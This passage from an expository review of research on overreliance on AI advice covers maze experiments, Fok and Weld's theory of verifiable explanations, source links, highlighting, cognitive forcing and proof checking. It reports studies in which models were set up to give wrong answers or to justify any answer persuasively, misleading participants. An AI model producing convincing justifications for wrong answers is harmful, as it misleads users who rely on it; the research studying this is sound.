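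Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this as a binary search, but the formula they print doesn't quite work as one. Someone who accepts 50 credits is then offered 25, but if they accept that too, the formula raises the offer to 37.5 when it should lower it. Even a person who always chose the route would end at about 33 credits, so the highest value the procedure could record is about 67. This may just be a misprint. If the software followed the formula, it would have understated strong preferences, but would have done so in every condition.

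Participants valued a highlighted route 17 credits more in a medium maze than in an easy one (5 to 29). In medium mazes, where 100 credits were worth $0.10, they valued it 19 credits more than a written route (10 to 28), so they were giving up about two cents more for highlighting. The amount is small, but someone who planned to accept the AI's suggestion regardless would have had no reason to pay anything for a route.

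### Did people check more, or just notice more?

Most of the results so far have another possible explanation. The researchers measured overreliance by which exit people chose, not by whether they had traced the route. A person can accept a wrong suggestion because they didn't check it, or because they checked it and missed the error. If v is the share of wrong suggestions that people check and e is the detection rate, then:

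Overreliance rate = 1 − v × e

Suppose people check half of the wrong suggestions and catch 60% of the errors when they do. The overreliance rate is then 70%. If a clearer display raises the detection rate to 90%, overreliance falls to 55%, even though people check no more often. Overreliance would also fall to 55% if people checked three quarters of the wrong suggestions and still caught 60% of the errors. Researchers who record only the final answers can't distinguish the two cases.

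The highlighted route probably took less effort to follow than a written list, and mistakes in it were probably easier to spot, since a line going through a wall is more obvious than one wrong word in a long series of directions. The effect of maze size is also ambiguous, because a person might try to check the AI's suggestion in a large maze, get lost, and settle for the AI's answer.

With the blue path, participants hardly had to decide whether to check. Blue appeared only when the AI was wrong, and participants practised with feedback beforehand, so they could have learned that blue meant "wrong" without looking at any walls. The result suggests that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but it is very weak evidence that making checking easier leads people to check more.

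In the bonus study, participants had the same kind of display at both bonus levels, so overreliance must have fallen with the larger bonus because they put in more effort, whether by checking more suggestions, checking more carefully or solving more mazes themselves. The bidding study also supports the idea that people choose strategically, because participants decided whether to pay for a route before they saw the answer. Neither study shows how much of the benefit of highlighting came from people checking more often.

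*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that required everyone to check. In it, 162 people judged answers that a language model had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model. The researchers discarded responses from people who didn't appear to have opened this material.

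| Material for checking | Time per answer | Answers accepted | Correct judgements | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 60% |

The last column is the overreliance rate calculated from the other percentages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. It varies threefold between groups, even though nearly everyone in all three opened the material. With only the final answers, a reader could easily have mistaken this for a difference in how often people checked.

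The model's explanation was the quickest material to check, but it also led to by far the most overreliance. The researchers had told the model to justify whatever answer it received, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The explanation therefore often gave people a reason to believe a wrong answer. The passages were a much better way to save time, making checking 28% faster than the full article with no clear loss of accuracy, although people who saw them also rejected more correct answers.

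*HoT* (2025) found a similar problem when a language model highlighted key facts in a question and in its own answer. The highlights helped people judge arithmetic and reading-comprehension answers about 15 seconds faster, but also made them more likely to accept the answers. Highlighting worked better in the mazes because the route always exposed the error. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when they let people verify an answer.

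### From mazes to language models

Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that mazes are far from most uses of AI. Little was at stake, and they don't know whether the results would carry over to medicine or law. Each task had one correct answer, unlike many generative tasks, such as writing an essay or a plan. Whenever the AI's answer was wrong, its explanation also contained a visible mistake in the route. A language model can give a wrong answer with a fluent justification that contains no obvious mistake, or a correct answer with a faulty justification.

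Before the maze studies, the researchers preregistered two experiments that were closer to using a language model, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with an AI's help. The text was one paragraph long in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. The predicted effects did not appear to be large, so the researchers stopped both experiments early and did not report the figures.

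They think the hard version was too easy. When asked how they used the AI, at least 7 of 17 people in the hard condition of one study and 17 of 57 in the other mentioned skimming, scanning or searching the text. None of these people had highlighting. The explanation is reasonable, but people also often skim when they check a chatbot's answer against a web page. If making checking easier has little effect whenever people can skim, it may have little effect in a lot of everyday language-model use.

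People don't always check answers, even when checking is easy. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, some people with high trust in chatbots accepted answers without checking them, even though they had fact-checking tools. Others checked by asking the same chatbot again. People also agreed more with a chatbot that had a warm tone, specifically when it was wrong, although the tone didn't make its answers harder to look up. Making a task more laborious can also reduce overreliance, as *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports for partial explanations.

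### What happens when mistakes cost more?

If people respond to incentives, raising the stakes should also make them more careful with language models. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model they used was almost always wrong. In three of the experiments, some participants gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer.

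In two of these experiments, people had to request the model's advice. Those with money at stake requested it on fewer questions, 4.9 instead of 5.4 in one experiment and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other. Their share of correct answers rose from 10% to 17% and from 11% to 16%. In the third experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and the share rose from 7% to 14%. As in the maze bonus study, money didn't make the errors any easier to see, so people must have changed how they treated the advice.

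This doesn't show that they checked it, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere. In two of the three experiments, money didn't change the accuracy of people without AI, which suggests that it led few people to use a search engine. More likely, people with access to the model ignored its advice more often and trusted their own memory. Even with money at stake, they did much worse than people without the model, who got between 27% and 33% of the answers right. But 10 cents is very little money, and the experiments can't show how people would respond to a model that was usually right.

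Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite effect with an image-diagnosis AI. Fifty-two people judged from pictures whether invented creatures had a bone disease, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 pictures. For the low-stakes group, the disease was mild, and participants could lose part of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75%. For the high-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, the bonus was £4.50 and the threshold was 90%. With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took longer to decide than the low-stakes group but were no more accurate, and they accepted more of the AI's wrong diagnoses.

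In the low-stakes group, people who had been right on their own were more likely to resist wrong advice when they took longer to decide. In the high-stakes group, the estimates imply that extra time made almost no difference. Johnson suggests that the pictures were hard enough to leave people unsure of their own judgement, and that under pressure they deferred to the AI. That explanation would fit the cost-benefit account if looking at a picture again rarely reveals an error, because higher stakes would then give people little reason to look again. The maze participants could trace a route to check it, but these participants could only take another look at the picture.

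The study is also small, and it may not have raised the stakes much in participants' minds. Both groups gave the task a median importance rating of five, the maximum. The bonus depended on overall accuracy, so the stakes of any single decision were less clear than in the mazes.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) directly recorded whether people chose to rely on an AI. In the study, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they saw an image classifier's suggestion and had to click either to accept it or to classify it themselves. This measures the decision to rely on the AI separately from whether people notice its errors, which the maze studies could not do.

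One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer, whether or not they used the AI's suggestion. A second group earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus a 3 pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the problem themselves. For a third group, the bonus was 6 pence but was available only when the AI had low confidence. The bonuses reduced how often people accepted a suggestion without trying the problem, from 50.5% in the first group to 13.0% in the second and 19.9% in the third.

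Accuracy differed much less between groups, at 64.3% in the first, 63.2% in the second and 65.3% in the third. When every image carried the extra payment, people often clicked to solve the problem and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. Holstein and colleagues report a rate of 45% for this, compared with 17% in the group with no extra payment, where people presumably agreed with the AI. Both payment schemes also made people reject more suggestions on images where the AI was better than they were. The experiment doesn't directly measure checking, because the only alternative to accepting a suggestion was to do the task alone.

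People also respond to how likely an error seems. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants put in less effort when the AI made a confident prediction, as the cost-benefit account predicts. Their effort was still not well judged overall, since they gave the AI's predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

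None of these later experiments varies the time or effort needed to check a language model's answer while also letting people skip the check and recording whether they do. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of checking time, predicts that when outputs are easier to verify, fewer errors will get through and the work will take less time overall. It tests two other predictions, but on AI reviewers instead of people.

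Much of the method for testing this on people already exists. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) logs whether people open a language model's links or run their own searches, and separately records whether they accept its answer. Researchers could give one group a link to the exact sentence that supports or contradicts an answer, and another group a link to the full 40-page document. If both groups opened their links equally often but the first accepted fewer wrong answers, the shorter check would have helped people find errors without leading more of them to check.

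## Which explanations, sources and tools make answers cheaper to check?

Fok and Weld's theory is that an explanation helps someone decide to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They admit that this may look self-evident, but most research on explaining AI has aimed instead to show how the system reached its answer. For a bank's model, an explanation might list the details of a loan application that counted most towards the model's prediction, such as income and age. That list could help an engineer fix the model, but a loan officer couldn't learn from it whether this applicant will repay.

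### What makes an explanation checkable?

Fok and Weld's comparison of mazes with NP-complete problems uses what computer scientists call a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes a correct answer quick to confirm. For example, if the question is whether the dots in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked dots match, the certificate is such a colouring, and anyone can confirm it by checking each link once. For a maze, the certificate is a route to the exit.

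A person who is shown a route can accept the AI's correct answers and solve only the mazes it got wrong. The person and the AI can then achieve what researchers call *complementary performance*, meaning they do better together than either would alone, even if the AI makes more mistakes than the person. Without the route, the person can only trust the AI blindly or ignore it, and neither approach does better than the more accurate of the two working alone.

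Fok and Weld argue that even a partial explanation might help, since a route covering 90% of the way to a maze's exit could still save the person enough effort. They also consider a maze with three exits, where the AI has to name the nearest one. If the AI draws only the route to that exit, the person can confirm that the route works, but not that the other two exits are farther away. Fok and Weld conjecture that this explanation would not produce complementary performance, but that the shortest routes to all three exits would.

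Fok and Weld did not test either conjecture, and the one about three routes seems to depend on how many loops the maze has. In a maze without loops, only one direct route leads to each exit, so the person only has to compare three lengths. In a maze with loops, the AI's route to an exit may be a detour, and the person would have to search for shortcuts to find out, because a route's length is only an upper limit on the distance to the exit. By Fok and Weld's own theory, then, three routes might not help much in a maze with many loops.

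The same kind of explanation can work for one task and fail for another, as two of their examples with highlighted text show. In the first, a user asks where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trustworthy biography that gives his birthplace, so the user can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it. The review praises the special effects and the theme but ends by calling the film terrible. The user can't learn that from the praise alone and would have to read the whole review, which is the original task.

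Whether an explanation describes the AI's real reasoning also matters little for checking a single answer. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and find an argument for it afterwards, and the argument may still be sound. Conversely, a full list of a large model's weights could describe exactly how the model works without helping someone check one answer.

Fok and Weld connect their theory to older research on how groups solve problems. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group working on a mathematical problem needed only one member with the correct answer, as long as that member could demonstrate it to the others. Demonstrating an answer requires a shared language or notation, enough information, a member with the ability, motivation and time to explain it, and others who know enough to recognise a correct solution. A language model has plenty of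 time to explain, but its explanation doesn't help a user check the answer if the user can't tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

### Twenty-nine results and how Fok and Weld sorted them

To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from 25 papers. For each result they recorded whether the explanation enabled verification and whether people and AI did better together than either did alone:

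| Did the explanation enable verification? | Better together | Unclear | Not better together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear cases, people and AI did better together, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. In 17 of the 21 failures, the explanation showed which features had influenced the AI, as in the loan example. The five successes were a trivia game, questions about Wikipedia, the mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations.

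The two columns match in all 26 clear cases. If the five "yes" labels had been assigned at random, the chance of this would have been 1 in 65,780, so luck is not a serious worry. But the labels themselves may be biased, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification when the results were already known, and they don't describe a procedure for deciding. Anyone who believes the theory will be tempted to look harder for a way to verify the answer in the studies where the explanation helped.

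Some of the labels are easy to defend whatever the results were. No explanation can verify a prediction that a defendant will reoffend or that a share price will rise, because the answer depends on events that haven't happened yet. Other labels are less obvious, such as those for two studies in which the AI gave written reasons for its answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld label one study as enabling verification and the other as not, and only the first showed a joint gain. Its explanations were interactive, which may well have made the answers easier to verify, but a person who hadn't seen the results might have labelled either study differently.

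Fok and Weld don't reply to this objection. They could point out that psychologists set out the requirements for demonstration decades before most of these experiments, so raters who don't know the results could apply those requirements to the same 29 cases. A successful prediction would be better evidence. The predictions by Vasconcelos and colleagues are some evidence, since the one for hard mazes held, though the one for medium mazes failed. The maze with three exits would be a good next test because the conjectures are already published.

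### What happens when a language model explains itself?

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of these explanations in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Their 308 participants each answered eight two-choice factual questions using responses from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Each response gave an answer, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, or both.

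| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed with wrong bare answers more often than with right ones, probably because the questions were so counterintuitive. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. On the log-odds scale, the effect for right answers was 0.60 (standard error 0.19). Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10, a difference in effects of 0.83 on the log-odds scale (standard error 0.27).

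Sources alone therefore did the most to reduce overreliance. When Theta gave both sources and an explanation, as many chatbots now do, people accepted wrong answers almost as often as when it gave neither. But Kim and colleagues note that sources alone could lower overall accuracy if the model is much more accurate than its users. On their figures, sources alone lead to the most correct answers only when the model is right less than about 57% of the time. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and people behave as they did with Theta. They would be right about 69% of the time with sources alone and 74% with both sources and an explanation, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

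Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, the model answered yes to the question about Brazil, then put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Readers could spot this with very little arithmetic and no outside source, yet people still agreed with the contradictory responses 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this gap.

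Explanations do the most harm when people rely on them to check an answer. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with help from ChatGPT's explanations or from retrieved passages. When the explanation was wrong, people judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% without help and 54% with the passages. They also spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones. Kim and colleagues report that the experiment had only 16 people in each condition.

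People may also judge the reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports an experiment with flawed chains of reasoning, in which people's trust in the model correlated positively with how far they agreed with its output (0.82) and negatively with whether they noticed the flaw (−0.45). Correlations can't show which came first, but these would be consistent with readers liking the conclusion and then only skimming the reasoning.

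In the study of threatened animals by Irons and colleagues, the model's explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had produced the original answers. People who saw the explanations rated that trust at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for those with the full article and 4.3 for those with three passages. They did not trust the explanations themselves any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages. Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that machines help people most by gathering information, and that people become worse at catching a machine's errors when it also recommends a decision.

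Gathered passages may leave out something important. For short answers, such as a study's location, people were about equally accurate whether they had the full article, the passages or the explanations. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were clearly more accurate than those with the explanations. They also seemed more accurate than those with the passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

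### Warnings, highlights and withheld answers

Many aids offer no evidence and only try to make people more careful. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested three of these aids on 400 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers.

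One group saw the advice as it was, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had been less certain of when it generated the text. For the last group they left out the recommended answer, so people had to work it out from the rest of the advice. The LSAT results cover only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice:

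| Advice on LSAT questions | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both reduced overreliance significantly (p = 0.01 and p = 0.002), while the effect of the reminder was borderline (p = 0.05). The first two also seemed to make people ignore more good advice, but on the LSAT this could be chance. The effect is clearer for the jars. Leaving out the final step of the calculation reduced how often people moved towards unhelpful estimates from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced how often they moved towards helpful ones from 91% to 67%. With highlighting, people adopted helpful estimates in full 30% of the time instead of 47%.

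Bo and colleagues measure appropriate reliance by dividing the rate at which people follow helpful advice by the rate at which they follow unhelpful advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 on the LSAT (p = 0.04), and no other aid improved it significantly on either task. This is weak evidence for reminders, because the paper makes 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, and about two of them should fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

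Fok and Weld's theory predicts roughly these results, because none of the three aids made the advice easier to verify. The reminder told participants to verify the advice but gave them no new way to do it, since the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. The highlighting marked words the model had given a probability below about 61%, with a stronger red for those below 37%. But a word can have a low probability merely because several synonyms would also have fitted, and a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer. Leaving out the answer made the advice more work to use. In the jar task, it nearly doubled the ratio of time spent on the advice to time spent on the first estimate.

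### How much time can an aid save?

*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest case of an aid that made checking faster without making it worse. A language model writes about a table of data, such as the statistics from a basketball game. Instead of typing a number, the model names the cell that contains it, and software fills in the value. A reader can then hover over "30" in the finished text and see who scored those 30 points.

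The references were very accurate. In basketball summaries, GPT-4 cited the right table cell 99.5% of the time. Searching the table for a matching number found it only 46% of the time, presumably because several players often have the same number.

Sixty people then checked four summaries each, two with references and two without. The researchers had put errors in some of the summaries by replacing a reference with one whose value differed by no more than two. People decided 20% faster with the references and were about as likely to find the errors, which is what a good aid should achieve.

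But a 20% saving changes few decisions. It would cut the treasurer's check from 25 minutes to 20, but for the newsletter a check is worthwhile only if it takes about 12 minutes or less. The aid matters mainly to people for whom checking was already almost worthwhile. It also covers only the values taken from the table. A summary might give the correct score and still describe a one-point win as a rout, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the text around a reference may be wrong.

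The highlighted facts in *HoT* saved slightly more time, about a quarter, but the 63 participants missed more errors with them. They wrongly accepted 45% of incorrect answers with highlights, compared with 28% without, and wrongly rejected 16% of correct answers with highlights, compared with 21% without. *HoT* argues that this trade-off is good in practice because models are right more often than wrong.

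By its figures, highlights improve people's overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the share of answers that people misjudge would fall from about 22% to 18.5%, but the share that are wrong and accepted would rise from 2.8% to 4.5%. Leaving aside the time saved, highlights would do more harm than good for anyone who loses more than about three times as much by accepting a wrong answer as by rejecting a right one, which probably includes the treasurer with the grant claim.

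### Do people open the sources?

Links to sources make an answer easier to check only if people open them, and most people don't. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a results page had one of Google's AI Overviews, people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% for pages without an overview. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% for pages without one.

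Those differences remained after the researchers accounted for search length and wording, although people may still have been looking for different things. The researchers reconstructed the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw, and they counted clicks only on the first three sources. More importantly, a person who wants to know how long to boil an egg has little reason to open a source. The 1% figure means that people rarely check answers through these links, but it doesn't measure how often they skip a check worth making.

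People in experiments open sources more often, but still not very often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that ChatGPT's users hovered over and clicked on references the most, about 22% and 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high even for systems whose references were less accurate. Kim and colleagues found that people opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where Theta gave any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time.

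People may open sources more often when they are being watched. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and the rate of opening sources was 64%. But none of the Gemini users in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues used Gemini's double-check feature, although a researcher was on the call.

Opening a source was also only a limited help. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Across all questions, those who opened a source took 2.1 minutes, compared with 1.1 for those who didn't. People who opened a source still usually ended up with Theta's wrong answer when it gave one, even though the sources were real, relevant and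 generally accurate. The links led to whole web pages, where readers still had to find the relevant fact.

Sources can also influence people who never open them. Some participants wrote that links made Theta's answers more credible, and 29 said they had gone against an answer because it had no links. Trusting an answer more when it has links is reasonable if the model tends to cite sources only when it has good ones. That would not be a good rule for Google's AI Overviews if Oumi is right that the linked pages often don't fully support even the correct answers.

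### Auditing where an answer came from

Some tools let users inspect the steps that produced an answer. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built one, *VArify*, for food scientists. It works with a chatbot that looks up facts in a database drawn from more than 155,000 scientific papers. An answer can be wrong because the chatbot misreports the facts it found, because it looked up the wrong facts, or because the database contains a mistake. VArify shows the evidence before the answer, so that people examine it before they have a conclusion in mind. They can then trace a claim to an excerpt from a paper, correct the search and generate a new answer.

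Six researchers with experience in food science tried the tool. They traced some discrepancies to the evidence or to how the system had interpreted a term, and used their own knowledge to notice gaps in the database. Lee and colleagues did not measure how long this took. A tool like this may well raise both the detection rate and the time and effort needed for checking, because it gives people more to inspect.

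Omissions remained hard to catch. In an example from an earlier version of the interface, a user asked why spinach was good for gout, and the system's table of recognised terms listed gout but not spinach. The entry for gout was correct, so the user could discover the problem only by noticing that spinach was missing. Lee and colleagues conclude that users cannot verify information that the system did not retrieve and that they do not already know. A café owner reading a lease summary that omits the liability clause has the same difficulty, unless the owner knows that leases often contain one.

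### Letting a computer do the checking

A computer can sometimes do the check instead. Suppose the treasurer asks the language model for a spreadsheet formula that adds up receipts, rather than the total. The treasurer can test the formula on an earlier year's receipts, whose correct total is known. The test takes seconds, and the treasurer can repeat it whenever the formula changes.

The test covers only the cases in it, though. If nobody got a refund in the earlier year, the formula could pass and still count this year's first refund as spending. Preparing good tests also takes work, so some of the effort of checking comes before the answer instead of after it. If the treasurer asks the model to write the tests as well, someone has to check them.

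Machine-checked proof can establish much more, because it can cover every possible case. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes both a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the rules. A proof that passes is valid even if a language model found it by trial and error, so a reader doesn't need to understand it or trust whoever wrote it. This is the purest example of Fok and Weld's certificate, since a person can confirm a proof of 10,000 lines without reading any of it.

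But the person still has to read the statement. The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match what the person meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. It therefore accepts a proof that n − (n + 1) = 0 for every natural number n, although in ordinary arithmetic the result is −1.

Suppose the treasurer's club wants proof that its accounting program never lets the balance fall below zero. If the program stores balances as natural numbers, the proof is trivial, because a club that has £300 and spends £500 will have a recorded balance of £0. The theorem is true and the checker accepts it, but the club is £200 in debt. A statement can also be empty because its assumptions contradict each other. A proof that a program is safe "for every account that is both open and closed" covers no accounts, but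 Lean would still accept it.

Reading a theorem's statement usually takes far less work than reading its proof, but it requires expertise. A one-line theorem may depend on many pages of definitions, any of which could differ from the ordinary meaning of the word. Shared libraries reduce the work of checking definitions, because mathematicians who reuse the same ones are likely to notice a bad one. A treasurer who can't read Lean would have to ask someone who can, or ask a language model to translate the statement into English and then decide whether to check the translation.

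## Do users weigh the costs, or fail to think?

Making checks easier can only change the behaviour of people who consider checking at all. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort, at least roughly, and skip a check when it isn't worth it. Others blame cognitive biases, arguing that people accept a wrong answer because it is fluent, or because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Habit could also be responsible, since someone who has accepted many answers may accept the next one without thinking.

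These accounts lead to different predictions:

| What changes | If people weigh costs | If they fall for a bias | If they follow a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost more | They check more, as long as checking can find the mistake | Little changes unless something draws their attention to the risk | Little changes at first |
| They learn which answers were wrong | They check more or less, depending on how accurate the AI turns out to be | Fluent answers still sway them | They change slowly |
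| Checking takes less effort | They check more | Little changes, because they weren't considering it | Little changes until they happen to try it |
| They have to pause before accepting | Little changes unless the pause alters the costs | They catch more errors | The pause may break the habit |

Researchers have trouble testing these predictions because they rarely record what users think or do between seeing an answer and acting on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) lists 18 relevant studies. All 18 examine whether people relied on the AI, but only six examine whether they checked its answers, and only two whether they were sceptical. If a bonus reduces overreliance, people may have decided that checking was worth the effort, or the bonus may just have made them more attentive.

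### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026) argue in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that people often stop thinking when an AI offers an answer. They call it *cognitive surrender* when someone adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast this with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps thinking.

Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven short problems designed to make a wrong answer come to mind first. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

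In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the problems and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. People consulted it on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy depended heavily on which kind of answer was on offer:

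| Condition | Problems solved correctly |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people. People working alone got 54% of the problems wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer, so many of those who followed the chatbot would have made the mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. If the chatbot affected only people who consulted it, its wrong answers led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations. Shaw and Nave also count everyone who followed a wrong answer as having surrendered, although some may have checked it and missed the error.

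Someone who accepted all the chatbot's answers would have scored about 50%, slightly more than people scored working alone, and with much less effort. People with access to the chatbot averaged about 51%. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the AI is more accurate than the user.

The better argument that users failed to think is that these answers were easy to check. Adding up the prices of the bat and the ball takes a few seconds, and someone who checked every answer would have beaten both the chatbot and the people working alone. But Shaw and Nave didn't reward correct answers until the third experiment, so people in the first had little reason to make even a small effort.

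In the third experiment, 238 people earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. Another 212 got neither the reward nor the feedback. People with the reward and feedback rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the other group, and followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6%. They were probably working harder on the problems, because suspicion of the chatbot alone would have made them reject more of its right answers too. They were also more accurate on a problem that everyone had to solve without the chatbot, at 64.2% compared with 42.4%.

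People who weigh costs would behave roughly this way, although the participants still followed more than half of the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave never tested the reward and the feedback separately. The reward gave people a reason to care about mistakes, while the feedback showed them that the chatbot was often wrong. The feedback may also have interrupted them often enough to make them think.

The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants 30 seconds per problem and the rest no time limit. A time limit makes careful thought harder, so people who weigh costs should rely on the chatbot more. Participants with the limit consulted it on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% for those without, and the two groups followed about the same share of its wrong answers (72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without). This counts slightly against the cost-benefit account, but consulting a chatbot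 also takes time, so the limit made both options harder.

### Making people think first

Before language models became common, researchers had tried to reduce overreliance by making people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, started from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. They argued that people rarely examine each AI recommendation and instead form a general impression of when to follow the AI.

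Their remedy came from medicine, where *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, are meant to interrupt automatic thinking. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some people saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, decide for themselves first, or wait 30 seconds.

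The three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion immediately, but didn't eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs helped people more if they enjoy effortful thinking.

These results also fit the cost-benefit account, because the designs changed what people saved by accepting the AI's answer. Someone who has to decide before seeing it has already done the task, so accepting it saves no work. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds for it can study the meal without losing any more time. It's not surprising that people disliked designs that took away an easy option, or that the designs worked best for people who find thinking less of a burden.

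*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* offers a better test, because it compares partial explanations, meant to make people think, with full ones. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network. In another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If a lack of thinking had been the main problem, the partial explanations should have worked best. The full ones probably did better because they left people with less work.

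Forcing people to think may also be impractical outside a laboratory. An expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* says that doctors and judges may put up with such obstacles, but users of consumer products typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, even when the effort would improve their decisions.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2022), in *when are cognitive forcing functions interesting*, suggests using these interventions as a baseline for judging more elaborate aids. The improvement from simply interrupting people gives an estimate of how much inattention matters. She expects the harder problems to be those in which people do think but start from mistaken beliefs or intuitions.

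### Warm chatbots and fixed habits

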